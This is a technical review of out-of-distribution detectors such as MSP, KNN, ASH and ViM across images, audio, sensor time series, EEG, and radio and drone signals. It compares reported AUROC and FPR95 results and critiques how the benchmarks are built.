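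*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared families of scores on convolutional networks and fine-tuned transformers. On convolutional networks, margin-based scores, which depend on how far the top class leads the others, were strongest on near-OOD inputs. Scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned transformers, most of the leading scores were based on reconstruction or residuals. ViM is partly a residual score, so its good results on ViT fit this pattern. On both kinds of network, simple probability scores detected misclassified inputs best, which agrees with the MSP results above.

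One proposed explanation for the differences is neural collapse, a tendency of classifiers to simplify their features during training. In the end state that *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes, the variation within each class vanishes, the class means spread out evenly in a space with one dimension fewer than there are classes, and the weights of the last layer line up with those means. A ten-class network would then use only nine directions for its training data, however many features it has.

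Real networks collapse only partly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that scores based on class centres or decision boundaries do better when the features are more collapsed and better aligned with the last layer. When the features are less collapsed, scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the feature data do better. With KNN, for example, all the training vectors of a class would coincide in a fully collapsed network, so for any k up to the size of the class, KNN would measure the distance to the nearest class centre. With less collapse, the individual training examples carry information that the centres don't.

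Collapse may still hurt detection overall. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites evidence that it makes ID and OOD inputs harder to separate, and that normalising the features partly offsets this. The account by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier concerns which detector does best on a given network, and they use it to predict a shortlist of detectors from measurements of the trained classifier, without any OOD data.

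*CORE* (2026) offers indirect support for using residuals on transformers. It compares the direction of each input's residual with the average direction for the predicted class. The average cosine similarity was higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs on every network tested, by 0.267 on ViT-B and 0.325 on Swin-B, but by only 0.048 to 0.086 on convolutional networks. Transformer residuals therefore seem to carry more information about class membership than convolutional ones. However, ViM can't use this information directly because it measures only the residual's length.

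Some evaluations now account for differences between networks. *TriScore* (2026) proposes a new post-hoc detector and compares it with 15 others, including MSP, KNN, ASH and ViM, on two convolutional networks and two transformers.

### How much of the gain belongs to the detector?

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the differences in AUROC among their possible sources. An interaction, marked × below, means that one factor's effect depends on another. For example, "recipe × detector" covers cases where a detector does unusually well or badly with a particular recipe.

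| Source of the differences | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.22 |
| Recipe × detector | 21.05 |
| Recipe | 9.69 |
| Recipe × detector × OOD category | 8.66 |
| Detector | 7.08 |
| Detector × OOD category | 5.30 |
| Recipe × OOD category | 3.39 |
| Residual | 10.62 |

The largest share reflects how hard the OOD inputs are, which a user can't change by choosing another detector. Only the four rows that involve the detector are relevant to that choice, and they add up to about 42%. About a sixth of that 42% is the detector's average effect across recipes and OOD categories. Half depends on the match between detector and recipe, and the remaining third depends on the OOD category, alone or together with the recipe.

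These proportions depend on which recipes, detectors and OOD sets the study included, and roughly a quarter of its networks had adversarial training, which is unusual in practice. Leaving out the near-OOD sets, on which all the detectors perform poorly, raised the recipe-detector interaction to about a third of the total variance and the detector's own effect to 10%. In every version of the analysis, the interaction was more than twice as large as the detector's own effect.

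The analysis also keeps the architecture and the training dataset fixed, though both can greatly change a detector's performance. In OpenOOD, ASH beats MSP on far-OOD detection by 10.5 points on ImageNet but trails it by 12.2 points on CIFAR-10. If the study had varied these factors, the share attributed to the detector would probably have been even smaller. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that published rankings are usually reliable for networks trained with the standard recipe. For a network trained differently, they recommend distance-based or statistical detectors such as KNN, or a separate test on that network.

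## How do the detectors fare on sound and on sensor time series?

Most of the evidence on sound and sensor time series concerns MSP, KNN and the Mahalanobis distance. None of the comparisons below includes ASH, and only one, on brain signals, includes ViM.

### KNN on recorded sound

*On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* tests KNN on two sound classifiers. One sorts human vocal sounds, such as coughs and sneezes, into the 6 classes of the Vocalsound dataset. The other recognises 31 spoken English keywords. Both are MobileNets trained from scratch on log-mel spectrograms of about one second of sound, and their accuracies are 90.75% and 90.05%. Each classifier's dataset serves as an OOD set for the other classifier, and six further datasets do so for both.

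The study compares KNN with MSP and two other detectors. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and nudges the input in the direction that raises its top probability, then uses the new top probability as the score. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient computed from the network's output. The study did not test ASH or ViM. The table gives the FPR95 (in %, lower is better) of MSP, ODIN and KNN:

| OOD set | Vocal sounds as ID: MSP | ODIN | KNN | Keywords as ID: MSP | ODIN | KNN |
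|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English keywords | 82.44 | 87.79 | 53.70 | – | – | – |
| Vocal sounds | – | – | – | 36.23 | 2.87 | 4.65 |
| Voxforge (speech in six languages) | 39.84 | 31.45 | 39.43 | 31.24 | 2.40 | 2.73 |
| CREMA-D (acted emotional speech) | 51.74 | 46.92 | 28.28 | 31.17 | 2.51 | 2.63 |
| ESC-50 (environmental sounds) | 58.25 | 53.75 | 49.00 | 34.00 | 5.50 | 9.75 |
| Spanish keywords | 81.58 | 88.23 | 46.20 | 67.33 | 56.21 | 39.37 |
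| Speech Commands | 79.59 | 83.72 | 48.96 | 73.01 | 63.44 | 52.29 |
| FluentSpeech | 57.58 | 55.87 | 42.05 | 42.82 | 7.30 | 7.62 |
| Average | 64.43 | 63.96 | 43.94 | 45.11 | 20.03 | 17.00 |

KNN has a lower FPR95 than MSP in all 14 comparisons, although the difference is only 0.4 points on Voxforge with vocal sounds as ID. Average AUROC rises from 84.85% with MSP to 92.40% with KNN for vocal sounds, and from 91.64% to 95.88% for keywords. The gain for vocal sounds is larger than any that KNN made over MSP in OpenOOD.

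The comparison with ODIN is closer. With keywords as ID, ODIN beats KNN on five of the seven OOD sets, and KNN has the better average only because of Spanish keywords and Speech Commands. These two sets also contain short spoken words, so they are the closest to near-OOD data here. On images, KNN tended to lose its advantage over MSP on near-OOD sets, but here it beat MSP on both, raising AUROC from 87.81% to 93.11% on Spanish keywords and from 76.12% to 84.14% on Speech Commands. The achievable AUROC on Speech Commands may be limited if any of its single English words are among the 31 known keywords, because a good detector should accept recordings of known classes.

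The study set k to 100 for vocal sounds and 5 for keywords but gives no procedure for choosing these values. It repeated the experiment with another network, EfficientNet-B0, and KNN again had the lowest average FPR95, at 16.71% for vocal sounds and 19.63% for keywords. But the new network also cut MSP's FPR95 on vocal sounds from 64.43% to 35.93%, a larger improvement than replacing MSP with KNN on the original network. The new network also removed most of KNN's lead over ODIN on vocal sounds (16.71% against 16.77%), while ODIN's FPR95 on keywords doubled to 41.01%.

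Useful features aren't enough if the score doesn't suit them. The study also applied five older outlier detectors to the MobileNet features that KNN uses, with vocal sounds as ID. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, had an AUROC of 76.70%. Local outlier factor, which compares the density around an input with that around its neighbours, reached 85.15%, about the same as MSP. A detector based on principal components had 51.92%, and an isolation forest, which isolates unusual points with random splits, had 52.09%. An ensemble of simple histograms had the lowest AUROC, 32.69%.

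### Machine sounds and averaging over time

Sound networks usually produce a feature vector for each short stretch of a recording and then average the vectors. Averaging may dilute a brief event. If one of 128 vectors is unusual, the average moves by only 1/128 of that vector's deviation.

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, replace the average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the vectors themselves. They start from a Mahalanobis distance, which they write as a sum over directions w_j:

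d² = Σ_j (w_j · z̄ − w_j · μ)².

Here z̄ is the average vector of the recording and μ is the average over the training data. AP-OOD computes a separate weighted average for each direction w_j, with each vector z weighted in proportion to exp(β w_j · z). It pools the training data in the same way. Setting β to zero makes the weights equal, which gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance if there are as many directions as features.

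A simplified version of their toy example shows how the weighting can separate recordings that have the same average. Suppose every ID recording consists of the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD recording consists of (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't tell them apart. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the ID recording has w · z values of 2 and −2, weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and a pooled value of 1.93. For the OOD recording, w · z is 0 for both vectors, so the pooled value is 0. The squared distance is therefore 0 for the ID recording and about 3.7 for the OOD one.

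Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD mainly for text but also tested it on MIMII-DG, a collection of industrial machine recordings. They trained a small transformer to identify 7 machines from their spectrograms, which it did with 97.6% accuracy, and used recordings of 8 other machines as OOD inputs. The transformer produced 128 output vectors of 32 features each. AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 22.35%, compared with 36.43% for MSP, and an AUROC of 92.86%.

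They also tested the energy score, KNN, the Mahalanobis distance and Deep SVDD, which learns to map normal data into a small region. They didn't test ASH or ViM. They present AP-OOD's result as an improvement on MSP's, so MSP was presumably the strongest of these baselines by FPR95. If so, KNN did worse than MSP here, unlike in the 2022 study. AP-OOD leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, but its own directions must be trained on ID data, so it takes more work to add than KNN.

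The test is to detect recordings from unfamiliar machines. In a related field, anomalous sound detection, the aim is to detect faults in familiar machines from their sound. Many recent methods in that field use a frozen audio network trained on other data and compare each new recording with stored normal ones. These methods have no classifier for the task and therefore no class logits, so MSP, ViM and the usual form of ASH don't apply. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances still do.

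Researchers in this field also disagree about how much averaging over time matters. Wilkinghoff, Yadav and Tan (2026), in *Temporal Pooling Strategies for Training-Free Anomalous Sound Detection with Self-Supervised Audio Embeddings*, point out that methods based on pretrained audio features almost always use the plain average, and argue that the alternatives deserve more study. *Scoring Backends Matter More Than Pooling* emphasises the choice of score instead. It keeps one audio network fixed and compares four scores on seven types of machine: cosine distance to the nearest neighbour, Mahalanobis distance, a PCA-based score, and a KNN distance adjusted for how densely the normal recordings cluster nearby. The two positions are compatible, because a better score can't recover information lost in averaging, and better pooling still needs a score that suits the features.

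### Time series with half the classes held out

*TS-OOD* covers 13 multivariate datasets from the UEA archive, a public collection for time-series classification, including data on hand movements, road traffic, spoken words and pen strokes. In each dataset, the first half of the classes are ID and the second half are OOD. The classifier trains only on the ID classes, and the test set contains equal numbers of ID and OOD examples. The ID and OOD examples therefore come from the same sensors and have the same length and number of channels, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a different recording set-up.

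The comparison includes MSP, ODIN, GradNorm, the energy score, ReAct, the Mahalanobis distance and DICE, which drops the less important weights of the last layer. It leaves out KNN, ASH and ViM. The eighth detector, deep feature modelling (DFM), comes in several versions. The PCA version works as follows:

1. For each known class, collect the penultimate features of its training examples and find their main directions with PCA.
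2. Project a new input's features onto those directions, then map the result back to the full feature space.
3. Measure the difference between the original and reconstructed features. A large difference suggests that the input doesn't belong to that class.

Like ViM's residual norm, DFM's score is a reconstruction error, but DFM doesn't use the logits, and it fits a separate subspace to each class instead of one to all the training data. Inputs like w in the toy classifier, whose ViM residual is zero, might still have a nonzero reconstruction error for each class.

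*TS-OOD* reports that most of the detectors did poorly and names DICE and ReAct as unreliable. The DFM versions did best with all three architectures tested: a one-dimensional ResNet, a transformer and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network). The ResNet was the best architecture on average and the LSTM was clearly the worst. Scores were generally low. In a separate experiment with contrastive training, the best way of altering the training series gave an AUROC of 63.4%, averaged over detectors and a selection of datasets. On one dataset, the average varied from 61% to 76% depending on how the series were altered.

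Contrastive training raised the average AUROC by 4.3% over ordinary training. ReAct and DICE improved noticeably, while MSP and ODIN hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar interaction between training recipe and detector on images. ReAct's poor results suggest that the related ASH might also do poorly, but they don't test it directly.

There are three reasons for caution about the detectors' ranking. Nilesh Ahuja, a co-author of *TS-OOD*, also led the work that introduced DFM, so an independent replication would be valuable. Each dataset has only one split, based on the order of its class labels, and holding out different classes might give different results. The training sets are also tiny, and ten of the 13 have fewer than 300 examples before the OOD classes are removed. The Handwriting dataset, for example, has 150 training examples for 26 letters, so with half the letters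 held out, the classifier learns 13 letters from about 75 examples.

Such small datasets cause problems for most of the detectors that store or model features. With six examples per class, KNN can't use a k above six without including other classes. The Mahalanobis distance requires an invertible covariance matrix, and 75 examples are too few to produce one for a network with 128 features. PCA reconstruction doesn't require an inverse, which may partly explain why it does better than the Mahalanobis distance here.

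*TS-OOD* also measured how closely each detector's AUROC followed the classifier's accuracy on known classes. With an ordinary ResNet, whose average accuracy was 73.7%, the correlation was 0.885 for DFM, 0.710 for energy, 0.690 for Mahalanobis, 0.491 for MSP and 0.400 for ReAct. A detector can have a high correlation and still be poor on every dataset, so these results don't support *TS-OOD*'s suggestion that distance and density methods may suit time series better. But better classifiers do tend to have better features for detecting new classes, so improving a weak classifier may help DFM more than it helps MSP.

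### ViM on brain signals

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested both MSP and ViM. (This is a different team from the one that proposed the energy score.) The signals are electroencephalograms (EEG), which record electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A classifier called EEGNet learned to tell whether a person was imagining moving the left hand or the right hand. The OOD inputs came from the same people imagining other movements, of the feet or tongue in a dataset with nine people (BNCI2014001) and of the feet in one with four (Zhou2016). The average AUROCs (in %) were:

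| Score | BNCI2014001 | Zhou2016 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.35 | 56.09 |
| Energy | 50.13 | 53.75 |
| DICE | 37.54 | 24.09 |
| ReAct | 53.69 | 64.41 |
| ViM | 55.93 | 60.62 |
| GRAM | 64.61 | 66.93 |
| Mahalanobis and KNN combined | 69.04 | 81.39 |
| TempDens | 69.89 | 85.74 |

GRAM compares correlations between a network's activations with those seen in training. TempDens is the new method. The study did not test ASH, and KNN appears only in the combined score.

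MSP is at chance on one dataset and not far above it on the other. With two classes, it depends only on the gap between two logits, so it measures how strongly the signal favours one hand over the other, and the signal from an imagined foot movement can also favour one hand. ViM improves on MSP by about five points on both datasets, roughly its average gain on far-OOD images in OpenOOD. But MSP starts from a much lower level here than on those images, and an AUROC of 56% is of little practical use for deciding whether to move a wheelchair.

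The gain also varied by person. ViM beat MSP for 9 of the 13 people but did worse for the three with the highest MSP results in the larger dataset and the one with the highest in the smaller dataset. For those four, the logits were evidently more informative than usual, and the residual seems to have added more noise than information.

The combined feature score did much better than ViM. It averages the squared Mahalanobis distance and the mean distance to the k nearest training features, without first putting them on a common scale. Squared Mahalanobis distances grow with the number of features, so they may dominate the average, and the result is weak evidence about KNN alone. Adding the energy score, which is computed from the logits, lowered the AUROC on these signals to 65.31% and 77.44%.

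TempDens adds a third score that uses the order of the data in time, which a single photograph lacks. The system examines two-second windows that start an eighth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows overlap by about 94%. Liu and colleagues expect the features to change smoothly while a person imagines a known movement and more abruptly otherwise. If f_t is the current feature vector, the score is the length of f_t − 2f_{t−1} + f_{t−2}, which is zero when the features move in a straight line at constant speed. This score alone had AUROCs of 67.72% and 78.68%, far above MSP, even though it never compares the input with the training data.

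Using earlier windows does not always help. When Liu and colleagues gave the ordinary detectors access to recent features, ViM fell slightly, to 53.70% and 60.25% on the two datasets, and GRAM fell below chance on both.

### Other datasets as the unknowns

Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) ran a much larger test in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used all 158 datasets in two archives, UCR (one channel per series) and UEA (several channels), treating each dataset in turn as ID and the other datasets as OOD. They counted an OOD dataset as near-OOD if it was the same type as the ID dataset, such as when both were heart recordings, and as far-OOD otherwise.

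Their own method, HyperTF, trains a network on both the signal and its frequency content, so it isn't post-hoc. The baselines include MSP and Mahalanobis, but not ASH or ViM. They also include KNN+ and SSD+, which apply a nearest-neighbour score and a normalised Mahalanobis score to networks trained with a supervised contrastive loss. The AUROCs (in %) were:

| OOD group | UCR: MSP | Mahalanobis | KNN+ | SSD+ | UEA: MSP | Mahalanobis | KNN+ | SSD+ |
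|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 54.45 | 91.90 | 93.14 | 93.83 | 55.19 | 87.56 | 91.62 | 93.44 |
| Far, human activity | 55.69 | 97.03 | 96.50 | 97.85 | 49.22 | 88.53 | 92.44 | 93.91 |
| Far, audio | 43.38 | 74.73 | 91.49 | 92.99 | 14.82 | 99.87 | 97.96 | 99.39 |
| Far, motion | 42.22 | 84.85 | 93.82 | 92.01 | 72.58 | 98.35 | 99.71 | 99.87 |
| Far, heart signals | 70.01 | 97.03 | 99.69 | 99.76 | 32.18 | 91.20 | 96.52 | 96.85 |
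| Far, spectrographic | 38.82 | 99.56 | 99.70 | 99.64 | 38.96 | 92.32 | 54.74 | 92.20 |

"Spectrographic" here mostly means measurements of light at different wavelengths, from samples such as coffee and olive oil, and not spectrograms of sound.

The distance-based scores beat MSP everywhere, usually by more than 30 points. HyperTF did better still in most groups, with a near-OOD AUROC of 93.94% on UCR and 97.76% on UEA. Unlike plain KNN, KNN+ requires special training, but an ablation on UEA comes closer to a post-hoc test. On a network trained with the ordinary loss, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 85.80% on near-OOD data and 87.97% on far-OOD data, compared with 93.49% and 95.33% for the normalised Mahalanobis score. Plain KNN therefore looks useful on time series, though it was not the best choice in this test. Lunardi and colleagues used k = 1, and a larger k might have changed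 the comparison.

KNN+ did badly on one group, multivariate spectrographic data, where its AUROC was 54.74%. SSD+ uses the same contrastive loss and reached 92.20%, so the training can't be the main problem. KNN+ had an FPR95 of 45.85%, which means it rejected the other 54.15% of OOD inputs, scoring each as less familiar than at least 95% of the ID inputs. These rejected inputs contribute at least 51.4 points of the AUROC. The accepted OOD inputs contribute at most 3.3 points, so on average KNN+ must have scored them as more familiar than about 93% of the ID inputs.

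So KNN+ separated some OOD inputs from ID inputs very well but scored most of the others as more in-distribution than the ID inputs. With k = 1, an OOD input needs only one close match in the bank to be scored as ID, while an ID input can be some distance from every stored example if the training set is small. UEA supplies only about 30 of the 158 datasets, so a single difficult dataset could have caused much of this result.

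### Was MSP at a disadvantage?

MSP's AUROC of 15% on multivariate audio is surprising, as is its near-OOD result, which is close to chance on both archives. The way the networks were trained may have put MSP at a disadvantage. A sign error in all the MSP results can't explain them, because reversing every score would turn the near-OOD AUROCs into about 45%, which is below chance.

Lunardi and colleagues state that all methods used a temperature of 0.025 and feature vectors normalised to length one. They also state that MSP and Mahalanobis relied on standard softmax training, so it isn't clear whether MSP's logits came from the normalised vectors.

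If they did, each logit would be the cosine of the angle between the input's vector and a class vector, multiplied by 40. A lead of 0.1 in cosine between two classes would become a lead of 4 in the logits and give an MSP of 0.982, while a lead of 0.2 would give an MSP of 0.9997. Above a lead of about 0.4, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so different inputs tie. Ties push an AUROC towards 50%, so they could explain some of the near-chance results but not the 15%.

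Normalising feature vectors to length one could harm MSP more. It removes the differences in length that handicap KNN but may help MSP, because the shorter feature vectors of OOD inputs give smaller logits.

Lunardi and colleagues also applied several scores to a HyperTF network trained with extra outlier data. The AUROCs (in %) on UEA were:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 46.85 | 49.41 |
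| Largest logit | 47.39 | 49.95 |
| Energy | 54.34 | 53.94 |
| Cosine to the nearest class mean | 94.11 | 96.56 |
| KNN | 96.83 | 94.97 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 98.23 | 97.42 |

The temperature used for scoring can't fully explain the poor results. The largest logit did as badly as MSP, and dividing every logit by the same temperature can't change which input has the largest one.

The gap between the second and fourth rows is harder to explain. In HyperTF, the largest logit is essentially the cosine between the input and the nearest learned class vector. The fourth score is the cosine between the input and the nearest average of the training features. If training had pulled each class tightly around its learned vector, the two scores should rank inputs similarly, but their results differ by about 47 points.

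The low temperature may still explain why the logit-based scores do worse than the distance-based ones, through its effect on training. In a two-class problem, once the correct class leads by 0.2 in cosine, its probability is close to 1, so training does little to move the features closer to the class vector. The features could then form tight clusters some way from the learned vectors, which would help scores based on distances to the features but not those based on logits. An error in computing the logit-based scores would also fit the figures.

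Outlier Exposure should make MSP work better, but FPR95 on near-OOD data was higher with it than without it, at 72.59% versus 66.99% on UCR and 76.06% versus 62.54% on UEA. The outliers used for training came from different types of data, so they may not have helped much, but the result still suggests that something about this set-up suits MSP badly.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that distance-based detectors work well on these networks, but weaker evidence that MSP fails on time series in general. To settle whether it does, someone would need to compute MSP and KNN on the same ordinary classifiers, with unnormalised features feeding the last layer and a temperature of 1.

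### Hold out classes, or use other datasets?

*TS-OOD* and Lunardi and colleagues disagree about where OOD test inputs should come from. *TS-OOD* argues that taking them from another dataset makes the task too easy, because brain signals, heart signals and factory sensor readings differ in ways unrelated to the classes. Lunardi and colleagues object that holding out classes assumes identical sensing conditions for known and unknown inputs, which is rare in practice. They add that holding out classes in datasets with few classes makes OOD detection hard to distinguish from open-set recognition, the task of rejecting new classes while still classifying the known ones.

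The details of the larger test support *TS-OOD*'s objection. Lunardi and colleagues stretched or compressed each OOD series to the length of the ID series, and repeated or dropped channels to match. UEA includes pen strokes with 8 time steps and ethanol measurements with 1,751. When the ethanol data are ID, each pen stroke becomes a chain of long straight segments and gains a third channel that is an exact copy of one of its original two. A detector could respond to either artifact without being sensitive to new classes.

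Restricting the OOD sets to the same type of data doesn't seem to have made the task much harder. The normalised Mahalanobis score in the last table even did slightly better on near-OOD data than on far-OOD data. In OpenOOD, by contrast, KNN's AUROC on ImageNet was 19 points lower on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images. This suggests that two sensor datasets of the same type still differ in obvious ways, such as the sampling rate or the equipment.

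The near-OOD groups also have the opposite problem, because some pairs of datasets appear to be the same data. UCR includes FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain, each with 2,850 test series of 301 steps in two classes, and their names suggest that they differ only in the size of the training set. If so, no detector could do better than chance on that pair, yet the protocol treats each as near-OOD for the other because they have the same type. UCR has about a dozen datasets of this type, so an ideal detector would average an AUROC of only about 95% on near-OOD data when either is ID. MixedShapesRegularTrain and MixedShapesSmallTrain look like another such pair. An AUROC of 94% on near-OOD data may therefore be closer to the maximum than it appears.

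*TS-OOD* goes too far in calling held-out classes the consensus in vision. OpenOOD, for example, takes most of its OOD images from other datasets. Lunardi and colleagues are right that testing on held-out classes can't show how a detector behaves when the equipment changes. *TS-OOD*'s test is closer to what happens when a new fault appears on a machine with the same sensors, and Lunardi and colleagues' test is closer to what happens when data come from an unfamiliar device.

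Neither test deliberately includes known classes recorded with a different sensor. A detector that rejected everything from a replacement sensor could therefore score well on both, even if the classifier still classified those inputs correctly. The brain-signal study comes a little closer to testing this, because its known movements were recorded in a later session than the training data. MSP and ViM may have struggled there partly because the signal for the same imagined movement changed between sessions.

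## How do they fare on radio and radar signals?

There is less evidence on radio and radar than on sound. Of the four studies compared here, two on drones test a softmax score, one on radar tests MSP by name, and one on base stations tests relatives of ASH. None of them runs KNN, ASH or ViM as a detector. The nearest thing to a comparison of MSP with KNN on radio is the satellite test by Guo and colleagues described earlier, in which a softmax-based score did slightly better than a neighbour-based one.

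### An unknown base station

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi used POWDER, a public set of recordings from a radio testbed in Salt Lake City. Four base stations transmitted standard 4G signals on two separate days, and a receiver at a fixed location recorded them. They treated one station as the unknown transmitter and trained a one-dimensional ResNet-18 to recognise the other three from segments of 512 IQ pairs, each scaled to unit energy.

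Each station on each day counted as a separate class, for a total of six. To tell a station's two days apart, the network has to use something besides the transmitter's hardware, such as the signal's echoes on the way to the receiver. Those echoes also differ between stations because the stations are in different places. Scaling to unit energy removes differences in signal strength but not in echoes, so the detectors may have rejected the fourth station partly because its location was unfamiliar.

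The study tested three shaping functions, ReAct, VRA and PLF, each followed by the energy score. It also tested an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct known signals and uses the reconstruction error as its score. The shaping functions have parameters to tune. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi first tuned them without any signals from the unknown station, by holding out known classes instead (a later section explains the procedure). The AUROCs (in %) were:

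| Detector | First day | Second day | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 93.1 | 49.7 | 85.8 |
| VRA | 95.0 | 69.6 | 90.7 |
| PLF | 93.2 | 75.8 | 90.2 |
| Autoencoder | – | – | 46.7 |

The averages in the last column overstate how dependable the detectors were, because the easy first day counts five times as much as the hard second day. The dataset has about 51,755 segments per station from the first day and 10,351 from the second. With equal weights, the averages would be 71.4% for ReAct, 82.3% for VRA and 84.5% for PLF, putting PLF ahead of VRA. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the unknown station's features overlapped more with those of the known stations on the second day. ReAct was at chance that day and PLF was 26 points better, so the choice of detector still mattered.

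Over both days, FPR95 was 53.5% for ReAct, 37.1% for VRA, 33.2% for PLF and 74.7% for the autoencoder. The study seems to treat OOD as the positive class in these figures. If the threshold were set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the combined figure would be the weighted average of the two days, which for ReAct is 36.0%, not the reported 53.5%. If OOD is the positive class, catching 95% of the unknown station's segments with PLF means rejecting about a third of the genuine ones.

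### What tuning on real unknowns added

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi also tuned the detectors on signals from the unknown station itself. When tuned on the second day's signals and tested on the first day's, PLF fell to the 45.0% mentioned earlier, while ReAct and VRA reached 87.6% and 86.6%. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi attribute PLF's collapse to overfitting, since it has the most parameters of the three.

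The variety of the tuning data seems to have mattered more than the amount. In another test, tuning on a random 0.1% of the unknown signals from both days (about 60 segments) gave PLF a combined AUROC of 89.6%. PLF must therefore have scored at least about 87.5% on the first day's signals, even if it was perfect on the second day's. That is far better than it did on the first day's signals when tuned on 10,351 segments from the second day alone. Tuning on 30% of the unknown signals raised PLF's AUROC to 93.5%, just 3.3 points above the result with no OOD data.

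The study doesn't report the plain energy score or MSP, so it doesn't directly show how much shaping adds. ReAct's result gives a rough bound, because with a high enough limit ReAct clips nothing and becomes the plain energy score. ReAct reached only 87.4% when tuned on 30% of the unknown signals, so plain energy probably did no better, provided the search included limits that high. If so, PLF's 93.5% is a gain of about six points over energy, but it relied on tuning data that a real user wouldn't have.

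VRA, which removes small activations as well as clipping large ones, beat ReAct on both days. This hints that pruning, the first step of ASH, helps on these signals, but the evidence is weak because VRA uses the same thresholds for every input and ASH doesn't.

The autoencoder probably fails because its reconstruction error mostly reflects the data and the noise, which look much the same from any station. A 4G signal changes constantly with the data it carries, and the transmitter's hardware leaves only small traces in it. A classifier has to keep whatever distinguishes the stations, so its features are a better starting point.

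All these figures come from a single unknown station. Hanna and colleagues had already found that results on Wi-Fi devices depend heavily on which transmitters are known, and the same recordings could be used to test each of the four stations as the unknown. The study shows that post-hoc detection can work on raw IQ samples, but it isn't enough to rank MSP, KNN, ASH and ViM.

### Unknown drones and the choice of input

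A drone and its controller exchange bursts of radio, and the communication protocol fixes the bandwidth and length of the bursts and the gaps between them. These patterns are visible in a spectrogram, which the drone literature calls a time-frequency image. Recognising a drone's model from these patterns is easier than recognising an individual transmitter, because the differences between models are much larger than those caused by hardware flaws.

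Two papers from one group at Xidian University test detection of unknown drones on DroneRFa, a set of urban recordings that covers 15 drone types and background noise. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fusion of ZC Sequences and Time-Frequency Images for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mostly keep the softmax score and change what the network receives. Besides raw IQ samples and time-frequency images, they use Zadoff-Chu (ZC) sequences, fixed patterns that many drones made by DJI send at the start of a transmission so that the receiver can synchronise. Each sequence has a number called its root:

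z_r(v) = exp(−jπ r v(v + 1) / V), for v = 0, …, V − 1,

where r is the root, V is the length and j is the imaginary unit. Comparing a recording with a locally generated copy gives a sharp peak if the roots match and only a weak response if they don't. The most frequently used root differs between drone types, so the peaks help to identify the type, and they survive noise that blurs the image.

The table gives the accuracy on the main identification task and the accuracy in detecting the unknown drone. Every row uses the softmax output for detection.

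| Input to the network | Identification (%) | Unknown-drone detection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw IQ samples | 66.77 | 13.62 |
| ZC peaks | 80.05 | 22.55 |
| Time-frequency image | 88.71 | 42.90 |
| Image and ZC peaks, joined directly | 92.07 | 53.01 |
| Both, fused, with channel weights | 94.37 | 70.56 |
| Both, fused, with spatial weights | 95.01 | 73.31 |
| Both, fused, with both kinds of weight | 96.18 | 78.80 |

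The detection rate rises by 65 points while the kind of score stays the same, so blaming the softmax score for the 13.62% in the first row would be a mistake. Replacing raw IQ samples with an image adds 29 points before any elaborate fusion, but the networks differ too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the input alone. The networks that identify known drones better also detect the unknown one better, much as *TS-OOD* found for several detectors on time series.

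Two other detectors that used the fused features detected less than the softmax score with channel weights, which detected 70.56%. Reconstruction error detected 59.66%, and an added branch that outputs a confidence value detected 62.71%. The comparison isn't quite fair to them, because Li and colleagues don't report the softmax score on fused features without weights.

The low figures are partly due to a hard test. The unknown drone in DroneRFa was hand-assembled with DJI communication modules, and the other 14 types are all DJI models, so this is near-OOD. Li and colleagues also report accuracy instead of AUROC, without saying what share of known signals the thresholds accepted. A detection rate of 13.62% therefore doesn't mean the score ranks signals worse than chance. On another dataset, RFUAV, they tested six drone types as unknowns, and the full method averaged at least 81.86% even on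 the types that don't use ZC sequences.

### A detector from vision on drone images

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminability-Driven Spatial-Channel Selection with Gradient Norm for Drone Signal OOD Detection*, keep to time-frequency images and compare ways of scoring them. All the methods below except the variational autoencoder build on a MobileNetV2. The AUROCs (in %) were:

| Method | AUROC |
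|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 83.17 |
| Added confidence branch | 84.55 |
| Softmax | 91.81 |
| Channel selection | 92.40 |
| Spatial selection | 93.17 |
| Channel and spatial selection | 94.56 |
| The same, with a gradient term | 95.77 |

Channel selection, which comes from work on photographs, gives more weight to the feature channels whose averages differ most between classes. Feng and colleagues retuned it for drone signals, but it beat the softmax score by only 0.6 points. They also added spatial selection, which does the same for positions in the image and gains 1.4 points. Both methods apparently use the energy score rather than softmax, so part of these small gains may come from the change of score.

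Position may matter more here than in photographs, because one axis of a time-frequency image is frequency. When Li and colleagues plotted the spatial weights in their own network, the weights were largest near the centre, where most drones' signals lie, and smaller at the edges. Tuning the receiver to a different centre frequency would shift every burst, so those weights may no longer be suitable, but neither paper tests this.

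The gradient term has a more basic problem. Feng and colleagues try to measure how unstable a prediction is by the length of the gradient of the top logit with respect to the final feature vector g. But the logits are a linear function of that vector, z = Wg + b, so the gradient is the row of W for the predicted class, and its length is the same for every input assigned to that class. As the paper defines it, the term subtracts a fixed penalty for each predicted class, so it can't separate stable inputs from unstable ones.

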